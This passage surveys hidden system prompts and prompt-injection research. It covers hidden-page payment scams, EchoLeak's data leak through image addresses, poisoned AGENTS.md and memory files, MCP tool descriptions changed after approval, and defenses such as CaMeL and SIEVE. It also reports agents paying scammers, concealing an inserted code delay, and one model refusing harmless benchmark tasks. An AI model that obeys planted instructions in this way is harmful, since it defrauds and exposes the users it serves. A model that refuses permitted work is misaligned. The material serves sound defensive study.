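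Newer models are also easy to steer. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, a 70-item political questionnaire. Each model answered it ten times under each of 12 political personas and ten times without one, for 63,700 answers. The choice of system prompt explained about 88 percent of the variation in economic scores and 93 percent in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3 percent.

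Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the high percentages are partly a result of choosing personas from across the political spectrum. The low percentage for the models is more informative, since a model that refused to adopt its assigned persona would have raised it. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also assigned political personas through the system prompt, but found that 58 to 66 percent of the variation came from differences between individual questions. The results probably differ because Bućan and colleagues combined the answers into overall scores, which evens out such differences.

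Both experiments used open, broad personas. An instruction to leave out one fact, like WhatsApp's, could completely change the answer to one question while barely changing the average across many questions.

### Testing for a known prompt

Outsiders who cannot read a prompt can still look for its effects. In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), Levin and colleagues proposed a statistical test for companies that suspect someone has copied their prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, explain how it works. Suppose the travel company discloses its system prompt, and an auditor with access to the same model wants to check that the public agent really uses it:

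1. The auditor asks the agent a set of questions, several times each, and puts the same questions to a reference copy of the model running the disclosed prompt.
2. Another program converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the embeddings for each side and calculates how similar the two averages are.
3. For each question, the auditor mixes the answers from both sides, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the similarity again. A computer repeats this many times.
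4. The *p*-value is the share of random splits that come out no more similar than the real one. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

If both sides use the same prompt, it does not matter which side an answer came from, so the real groups should look like random ones. A higher *p*-value means only that there is insufficient evidence of a difference; it does not prove that the prompts match.

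Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for ideological steering by comparing a service's answers with its earlier ones. They added religious views or belief in a conspiracy theory to the system prompts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. With 100 comparisons per model and topic, the test was right 95 to 100 percent of the time, even though the conspiracy prompts told the models not to mention their beliefs. It was also right in all 50 comparisons with Grok 4's long published prompt, although these involved only one altered version. Even typing errors in a prompt can produce a positive result, so such a result does not mean that anyone has changed the model's views.

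Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, studied a harder case, in which someone who copies a prompt may reword it and run it on another model. They collected 288,000 answers from four families of models. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen comparison with a copied prompt scores higher than one with an unrelated prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC averaged 0.876 when both prompts ran on the same model and 0.725 across different models. On one set of short-answer questions, adding a one-sentence instruction to use a formal tone lowered AUC from 0.978 to 0.547. Chen and colleagues describe their method as a tool for verification rather than discovery.

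Hidden instructions can also make an honest provider appear to have substituted a different model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, examined tests of whether a service runs the model it advertises. When they added system prompts but left the model unchanged, two existing tests based on the text of the answers wrongly indicated a different model 67 and 53 percent of the time. Their own test records which of several equivalent tools the model chooses, such as one of three calendars. It made this error 7 percent of the time and still detected every real substitution among 630 pairs of models.

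If a service's wording differs from the reference but its choice of tools does not, it may be running the right model with hidden text added. Wang and colleagues found this pattern at commercial services and checked it against the number of input tokens. A count too high for the customer's request suggests added text. This check can reveal an addition even if nobody has guessed its content, but only if the provider includes the addition in the count.

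### Why a passed test cannot rule out an addition

The auditor's test compares answers under the disclosed prompt with answers under the same prompt plus a hidden addition, using a particular list of questions. If the addition doesn't change the answers to those questions, the test won't detect it, however many answers the auditor collects. For example, WhatsApp's note about privacy law applied only after a user mentioned legal action, so an auditor who asked about backups and group chats could have received the same answers with or without it.

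Auditors who pick questions at random need many of them to find a rule that rarely applies. If a hidden rule affects one question in a thousand and the auditor picks 25, the chance of including an affected one is 1 − 0.999^25, or about 2.5 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need about 3,000 questions. Someone who already suspects a rule about regulators can ask about regulators directly, so these methods work much better for confirming a suspicion than for finding an unknown instruction.

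The comparison also requires a reference copy without the hidden prompt. An auditor can run a clean copy of an open model, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-5. If the auditor ran the reference copy through OpenAI's API, GPT-5's hidden prompt would be present on both sides, and the comparison would not reveal it. Comparing a service with its own past can miss hidden text in a similar way. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the problem as a comparison between two points in time, so text already there at the first would be part of the baseline. Even when such a test finds a change, the cause could be retraining rather than a new prompt.

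A commitment to the complete context would not depend on choosing the right questions, but for a closed model, only the provider could make that commitment.

### The argument over secrecy

Providers add text for several reasons. Anthropic says its system prompt gives Claude up-to-date information, such as the current date. A reminder lets a provider respond to one risky message without making the model more cautious in every other conversation. Operators also have reasons to keep bots away from certain subjects. Cornelißen cites a ruling against Google by a court in Aachen, Germany, to show that a company is legally responsible for what its bot says.

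These arguments mostly justify adding text, not keeping it secret. Developers may want secrecy because attackers who can read a safety instruction can look for ways around it. They may also have a commercial reason, since a prompt may be the main difference between two products built on the same model. Both reasons are weaker if secrecy fails in practice. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers extracted prompts from commercial systems more than 80 percent of the time, and WhatsApp exposed its own instructions by mistake.

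Hidden text harms people who don't know it exists. If WhatsApp's bot never mentions a regulator, a customer cannot tell whether it lacks the information or was instructed to withhold it. If an agent's behavior changes overnight, its developer cannot tell whether the provider changed the model or the hidden prompt. Asking the model may not help. Neumann and colleagues note that a system prompt Microsoft suggested to its customers instructed the model to decline to reveal its rules.

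Disclosure can also be partial. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and notes that the prompt differs in other chats. Cornelißen advises companies to write bot instructions they would be willing to see on a front page. Cornelißen also recommends answering questions about users' legal rights with a fixed response approved by lawyers instead of banning the subject.

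A provider could also publish a commitment to its confidential text and let only an independent auditor read that text, as in the travel company's case. Everyone else would have to rely on the auditor's judgment, and reasonable people may disagree about what counts as steering, as Breckman and Cornelißen did over WhatsApp's notes.

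## Web pages and documents that carry instructions for agents

WhatsApp put hidden notes for its own chatbot on its own pages. A stranger can also place instructions in a web page, email or calendar invitation and wait for somebody's agent to read them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never communicates with the agent directly.

### Websites that asked agents for money

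*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the security company Zscaler released in early July 2026, describes two campaigns of this kind. The first involved ten websites, each with its own repository under a single GitHub account. The site Zscaler examined most closely posed as documentation for a Python library. Its owner filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error might find it.

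The page asked human visitors to pay for a developer key and contained two more versions of the request for machines, one in text positioned outside the visible part of the page and the other in metadata that normally helps search engines interpret a site. Both versions presented a $3 license as a routine step toward fixing an error. Visitors could pay by card or in the cryptocurrency ether, and those who paid in ether got a fake key. Other sites in the group asked for small sums to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

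It is unknown whether any agent paid outside a test. The attacker's ether wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks. Card payments would not appear in the wallet. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), mentions "financial losses," but Zscaler documented no victim.

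Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested the attack on it in a sandbox without real money. Four of the 26 models it tried made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The agent had no spending limit and could choose which tools to use, which made the attack easier. A limit might not have helped much, though. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the sums small to stay within agents' usual limits. Banker recommends that a person approve every financial transaction.

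The second campaign was a fake site for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official one, which could lead an agent to send its user there. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page.

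### EchoLeak and the attacks that followed

A year earlier, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot had shown that an email could be enough to steal a company's data. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and any files the employee has access to. Researchers at Aim Security found the weakness, which they named EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions, putting confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

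The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for links in Copilot's answers, and its list of websites from which the app could load images. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and knew of no customer who had been attacked. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production AI system, though only the researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

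*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft in its own network records. OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of victims.

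*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams disclosed attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Only one attack used injection through content, with an email that planted a false entry in an assistant's memory. The best-known of the others involved Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a user's click and start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar.

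Unlike a poisoned page, a forged click sends the agent a genuine command that the user never gave. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the attack in May by restricting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks, but had not completely fixed the flaw by July 14. By default, the user had to approve the task before it ran, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately.

In August, the security company Zenity demonstrated successful attacks delivered through content that agents read. CTech describes a malicious email that got Claude in Chrome to extract data from Gmail and share the user's Google Drive with the attacker. A calendar invitation gave the researchers access to local files and a password manager through Perplexity's Comet browser.

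Many of these attacks fit a pattern that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta suggests a "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher at Pillar Security, considers both ideas useful but incomplete, and points to research in which attacks worked with only two of the properties (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The fake license illustrates how this can happen, since an agent with a wallet can lose money without reading private data.

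### How often attacks succeed

AI companies and independent researchers measure how often models follow planted instructions. Anthropic includes such tests in its system cards, the capability and safety reports that accompany its models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

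The system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows that the success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

For an independent comparison, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks, for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent has to work out what to do from the emails and documents it reads. Both papers first measured how the models did without any special defense.

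| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 per target | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
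| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.5 | Team of agents | 949 attacks | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | Team of agents | 949 attacks | 1.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Team of agents | 949 attacks | 36.1% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 mini | AgentLure | 320 attacks | 22.5% | Liang and colleagues |
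| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentLure | 320 attacks | 33.1% | Liang and colleagues |

The table leaves out the newest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. It suggests that leading models have become much harder to mislead, but its rows cannot be ranked against each other. Some rates are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, while others are the share of targets compromised at least once in many attempts, and no simple formula converts one into the other. If each attempt on Opus 4.6's desktop had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 95 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always would. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, so some scenarios must have been much more resistant than others.

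An attack's success also depends on how the instruction is worded. Liang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on AgentDojo with four versions of the same malicious requests. The least effective version succeeded 1.7 percent of the time and the most effective 41.3 percent. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can therefore make a model look safe when other attacks might succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues give this warning about GPT-5.5's perfect score, and cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model.

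A model can have a low attack success rate for reasons other than good judgment. Only 2.1 percent of the attacks on teams of agents succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it also completed only 28 percent of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks and became unusually cautious.

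Even zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios leaves some doubt. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of 2.3 percent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also do not choose attacks at random, and they can repeat whatever works against many agents.

### What a record of the page can do

Suppose a developer's agent pays for the fake license, and its operator has logged a commitment to the complete context of every call. The log would be accurate and every hash would match, because nobody altered the page on its way to the model.

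If the operator had also kept the text, the log would show an investigator that the request for money came from the page and not from the developer or the operator, even if the site's owner had since deleted the hidden part. Such records could also help establish whether any agents paid in the July campaign, which is still unknown. In the EchoLeak attack, the email's instructions kept Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer, so the employee had no sign of where the trouble came from. A log of Copilot's context would have included the email. For an attack like ShadowLeak, the log would have to come from the provider, because the agent ran on the provider's servers.

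The agent would still have made the payment, because a matching hash does not show whether the model should obey the text. An operator could restrict the agent to pages whose hashes the operator had already approved, but then the agent could not look up anything new. A rule that ties authority to the source of a text could stop the payment. For example, it could allow the user's request, but not a web page, to start a purchase.

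Providers already train models to follow a rule of this kind, and the success rates above measure how often the training fails. The alternative is to enforce the rule with software outside the model. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and SIEVE, from Sichuan University, do this in different ways.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the page

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in the spring of 2025. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" toward a robust solution. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models, only one of which sees untrusted text.

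Suppose a developer asks an agent to look up why a library fails to install and to email the explanation to a colleague, Ana. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the design, which would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no web pages. It writes a short Python program that searches for the error, opens a result, gets a summary and emails it to Ana.
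2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the page as a variable, and the planning model never sees what the variable contains.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the page and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot send or buy anything.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the values against security policies, such as a ban on sending private data to people who are not allowed to see it.

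If the page is the fake documentation, its hidden text may end up in the summary, and Ana may read that she needs a $3 license. But the agent cannot buy the license, because the program has no payment step and the page cannot add one. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence the values the program handles and which existing branches it takes, but it cannot create a new branch.

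Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in their teams its own CaMeL, without any additional security policies. The average attack success rate across the five models fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. All the remaining successful attacks happened when one agent passed work to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. The first agent fetched the data, which included a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie but also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

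This problem does not depend on a particular model. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that it can arise in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one of them has a tool that returns untrusted text. The proof assumes that an agent can use the result of one tool call in the next. If the agent that reads the untrusted text has an agent below it, it can therefore include the text in an instruction to that agent. Otherwise, it can return the text to the agent above, which can include it in a second instruction. Either way, the text reaches an agent as a trusted request.

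The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model gets the instruction, while any data from tools travels separately as variables the model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded.

The extra security makes the agents less useful. On a set of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, ordinary CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem can try something else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows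 for it. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack in the comparison even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL made it complete fewer tasks with no measured gain in security. Any gain would come from attacks that the benchmark did not include.

CaMeL also leaves some attacks possible. The fake DeBank site could still deceive the quarantined model, and the agent would then pass on the wrong address while following its plan exactly. If a user asks an agent to buy whatever license a library needs, the plan will include a payment, and only a policy about approved sellers could stop the money from going to a scammer. Somebody has to write those policies, and Peters-Gill and colleagues left them out of their tests because any selection would have been arbitrary.

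Researchers have also questioned CaMeL's interpreter. Garby, Gordon and Sands found that it can lose track of a value's origin when the value depends indirectly on untrusted data, for example because a condition based on that data caused the program to skip a step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that some Python features make programs hard to analyze in advance, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. Still, it considers CaMeL's checks a useful addition to a sandbox. A sandbox that lets an agent send email cannot distinguish a legitimate message from one that leaks data, whereas CaMeL can take into account where the contents came from.

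### SIEVE: checking each action against the request

An agent cannot plan some tasks until it has read the documents they depend on. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bill document contains the correct account and a planted demand to pay a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document, so a rule that treats the whole document as trusted or untrusted would allow both or block both.

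SIEVE lets the agent read the document and checks each action the agent proposes. Before the agent starts, a language model uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to build an "intent graph" of the expected tool calls and their order. The graph also records where each detail of a call should come from. For example, it records an amount of $50 in the user's request as a fixed value, while an account number might have to come from a particular field in an earlier result. If the earlier result is free text, the graph can only identify the whole text as the source.

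Ordinary code then compares every proposed action with the graph. The action goes ahead if it matches exactly one expected call and all its details have the expected values. If anything differs or remains unclear, the action goes to a second stage, which calculates a score:

*S* = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

All four components range from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how similar the agent's stated reason is to the user's request. Necessity is a language model's estimate of how much the task requires the action. Source rates the reliability of where the information came from, and risk is a fixed value for each tool. SIEVE approves the action if *S* is at least 0.8, blocks it if *S* is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user.

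A money transfer has the maximum risk of 1, so the last term is zero. If relevance is 0.8 and the source rating is 0.5, those two components together contribute 0.13. SIEVE then approves the transfer if the model rates its necessity at about 0.96 or higher, blocks it at about 0.53 or lower, and leaves the decision to the user in between.

On AgentLure, SIEVE reduced the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro from 33.1 to 5.9 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 97.5 percent of its tasks, compared with 100 percent without SIEVE. A stricter system, IPIGuard, let through 2.8 percent of attacks but completed 42.5 percent of tasks. On AgentDojo, with DeepSeek-V3.1, SIEVE reduced the success rate of attacks from 12.0 to 0.3 percent and lowered task completion by about two percentage points. SIEVE lowered task completion much less than CaMeL did, but the models and tasks were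 different, and SIEVE does not offer the same guarantee.

Even when a defense blocks an attack, the agent may fail to complete the user's task. With SIEVE, the share of AgentLure tasks completed under attack fell from 47.5 to 43.8 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 31.9 to 20.6 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. A language model answered SIEVE's confirmation requests in place of the user, so the tests did not measure how carefully busy people would answer them.

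The design's main weakness is that 70 percent of the score depends on a language model's judgment. That model judges necessity using the agent's history, which can include the attacker's text, and in most tests it was the same model as the agent. The fake documentation was written to make a payment look necessary. Liang and colleagues tested such manipulation by giving another model SIEVE's scoring rules and having it rewrite each attack once. The success rate rose from 5.9 to 7.5 percent, and a persistent attacker could make many more attempts.

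In all 19 attacks that succeeded in the original AgentLure test, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced the contents of that source. For example, a user asked the agent to do what a calendar event for an introductory meeting required. The attacker had replaced the event's contents with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and SIEVE approved the action.

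The rule about authority worked as intended, since the user had delegated the decision to the event, but the agent had no way to tell the original event from the altered one. Liang and colleagues conclude that telling them apart requires "an external trust anchor," meaning evidence from outside the agent's own records. A signature from the event's author could provide that evidence if the agent knew whose signature to expect.

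## Altered instruction files, tool descriptions and memories

Agents load some text in every session and treat it as trusted, including instruction files, tool descriptions and notes saved from earlier work. Someone who changes this text once can influence many later sessions, even those in which the agent reads no malicious web page or anything else from outside.

Coding agents read standing instructions from plain text files on the developer's computer. OpenAI's Codex reads files named AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads files named CLAUDE.md. A developer might use such a file to explain how to run a project's tests. The file works much like a system prompt, except that other programs on the same computer may be able to edit it.

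### Haiou's advertisement

Haiou is a free bundle of instructions and settings for Codex. It is a jailbreak, meaning it tries to get the model to ignore its safety rules, and it adds material for security work such as reverse engineering. *Prompt Adware*, which the security company Check Point released on November 3, 2026, warned that this kind of bundle can manipulate an agent's instructions.

Haiou adds text to Codex's global instructions, which apply across projects. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) reports that ordinary greetings such as "hello" then trigger an advertisement for a third-party AI gateway. Starting a new conversation does not remove the advertisement, because Codex reloads the instructions in each session. Check Point's Drimel (2026) points out in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security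 risk* that security staff may overlook such a change more easily than a malicious program, because it is ordinary language in a configuration file.

Check Point thinks the author probably gives Haiou away to find customers for the paid gateway. OpenAI does not officially offer Codex in mainland China, so people there may be looking for another way to reach it. By early November, 403 GitHub users had starred Haiou and 77 had forked it, but these counts don't measure how many people installed it or saw the advertisement. Codex-X, a Chinese tool for configuring Codex, also included the bundle.

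The only harm Check Point observed was the unwanted advertising. It did not see Haiou steal company data and has no indication that the gateway is malicious. It also found evidence that the developer had experimented with Claude Code. In Check Point's tests, Claude Code recognized the injected instruction and declined to follow it. Drimel worries more about what others could do with the same technique, such as quietly biasing an agent's technical advice.

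The gateway could also become a bigger problem than the advertisement. Drimel cites academic research on other gateways that intercepted users' data, exposed their cloud access keys and sometimes inserted tool calls.

### A software library that rewrote AGENTS.md

Haiou's users chose to install a bundle that changes their agent's instructions, though presumably they didn't install it for the advertising. Instruction files can also change without the user choosing it. NVIDIA's post *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (dated April 20, 2026, according to Vaughan's 2026 *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*) describes a simulated attack through a software library. Most programs depend on libraries written by strangers, and a library can run its own code on the computer that builds the program.

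NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious library, added it to a small project, and asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library put its own AGENTS.md file in the project. Codex followed that file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program, along with a comment that kept the delay out of the summary reviewers would see. The altered program that NVIDIA published still had the old greeting.

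NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI asked what risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary malicious library, and whether a developer could see the delay in the changed lines. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since a library that can rewrite AGENTS.md can already run code.

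The attack still gives the library's author an added advantage, because the delay arrives as part of the agent's work with a summary that omits it, and a reviewer who trusts the summary may approve it. Anyone who reads the changed lines would find the delay, but NVIDIA doubts that human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code agents write.

A malicious instruction file does not always have a measurable effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on 36 programming tasks with files that either presented removing safety checks as good practice or simply demanded it. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, depending on the agent and the file. If each share covers all 36 tasks, that range runs from three fewer secure solutions to two more, which could easily be chance.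 The agents differed sharply in what they told the developer about the file.

### A tool description that changed after approval

The model decides when and how to use a tool by reading the tool's description. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The service, known as an MCP server, supplies the descriptions, so whoever runs the server can change them. On April 1, 2025, the security company Invariant Labs warned in its *MCP Security Notification* that a description could be changed after a user had approved the tool, which it called a "rug pull."

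Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated one. The company connected the coding agent Cursor to a WhatsApp account and to a second server, which offered a tool for looking up a random fact. The tool's description was harmless the first time the server started. From the second start, it contained instructions about the tool for sending WhatsApp messages. When the user asked Cursor to send a message, Cursor sent it to the attacker's number instead, along with the user's chat history.

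Cursor did not have to use the random-fact tool for the attack to work, because the descriptions of all connected tools enter the same context. For the same reason, running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed only a short greeting unless the user scrolled sideways. Some apps showed users a tool's description at first but did not notify them when it changed.

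Invariant Labs also placed the instructions in an incoming WhatsApp message. This attack worked too and leaked the user's contacts. It was slightly harder to carry out, possibly because models learn to give tool output less authority than tool descriptions.

Tool descriptions can still change without review in some setups. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical case in which a company's agent uses an outside tool to process invoices. The tool's name and the summary shown to people stay the same, but its full description now includes an instruction to attach information about thirty unpaid invoices to the agent's request. If the company's software does not require new approval when a description changes, the new instruction takes effect immediately.

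### Malicious rules in memory files

Some agents also keep files of preferences and lessons from earlier sessions. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues at the University of Washington (2026) studied what happens when such files already contain a malicious rule. They created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules in it. The rules were to expose a private login key in new code, install an outdated package with known security flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. The user then made an ordinary request, such as adding an algorithm to a program or asking for spending advice.

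The researchers ran each combination ten times. The table shows how often the agent did what the planted rule called for:

| Agent and model | Expose the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never exposed the key, but both usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction to install the package but never ran the installation, so its score of zero does not mean that it spotted the danger.

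The columns cannot be used to tell which goal is easiest for an attacker, because each rule was in a different file. Ten trials also leave a lot of uncertainty, because an attack that works 26 percent of the time would fail all ten about once in twenty. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the key test with Haiku 4.5 as the start of a longer sequence, the success rate was 60 percent rather than 80.

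In that longer sequence, the user made the first request, then an unrelated one in a new session, then another like the first. The rate at which Haiku 4.5 exposed the key rose from 60 to 100 percent. By then the project contained code from the first session that already exposed the key, which apparently made adding more seem normal.

Models that resisted a rule did not always remove it. Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key every time, but the key rule was still in the file after all ten sequences. When it noticed the credit card rule, it warned the user and usually left the deletion to them. This caution seems reasonable for an agent that edits someone else's files. However, a user who later switches to a weaker model would expose that model to the same rule. The Codex models edited more readily. The key rule survived in none of GPT-5.2's sequences and in 20 percent of GPT-5.5's, and both models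 replaced it with safety rules of their own. GPT-5.2 also moved the instruction about the flawed package into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, without recognizing it as malicious.

### How outside text gets into memory

Gadgil and colleagues planted the rules themselves because agents rarely copied malicious instructions from outside content into their trusted files. They suggest that agents treat these files as more privileged, but they do not report a success rate for those early attempts. A rule could also arrive in a configuration that a user copies from an online forum, or through malicious software. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious package changed Claude Code's memory across all projects, a route that Anthropic has since blocked.

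Companies have also tried to alter assistants' memories for marketing. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button passes the instructions to the user's assistant, which might then remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first in later conversations.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents saved malicious text much more readily. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,896 cases with mostly simulated tools. In most cases, the agent came across malicious text while handling one request, and the researchers checked whether the text caused harm during a later, harmless request. The text could stay in the conversation, in a memory store, or in a "skill," a reusable set of instructions for a type of task. For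 comparison, the researchers also ran attacks meant to work during the original request.

The table gives the average success rate across the seven models:

| What the attacker planted | Original request | Later, through the conversation | Later, through memory | Later, through a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
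| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Agents tried to save something to memory or a skill in 66 to 84 percent of runs, depending on the type of attack and where the text went. Gadgil and colleagues saw a different result, probably because the two experiments required different actions from the agents. Li and colleagues gave their agents tools designed for saving information, whereas Gadgil and colleagues tried to get agents to rewrite trusted instruction files. The two teams also tested different models, and Li and colleagues included none from Anthropic.

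An injected instruction may work better once the agent has saved it, because its source is no longer clearly marked. Text on a web page reaches the model as tool output, which models learn to distrust. Once saved as a preference or a procedure, the same text looks like something the user wanted. *MemHarmBench* (2026) also warns that an agent may keep an outside instruction as a rule and apply it after the original content is gone. A filter that examines only the pages and emails in the current request would then miss the instruction.

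False information can cause harm even if the agent never obeys the attacker. In one simulated case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent chose the right tool but used a product number that the attacker had supplied earlier, so it deleted the wrong item. A user who checked only that the agent had deleted a product might not notice the mistake.

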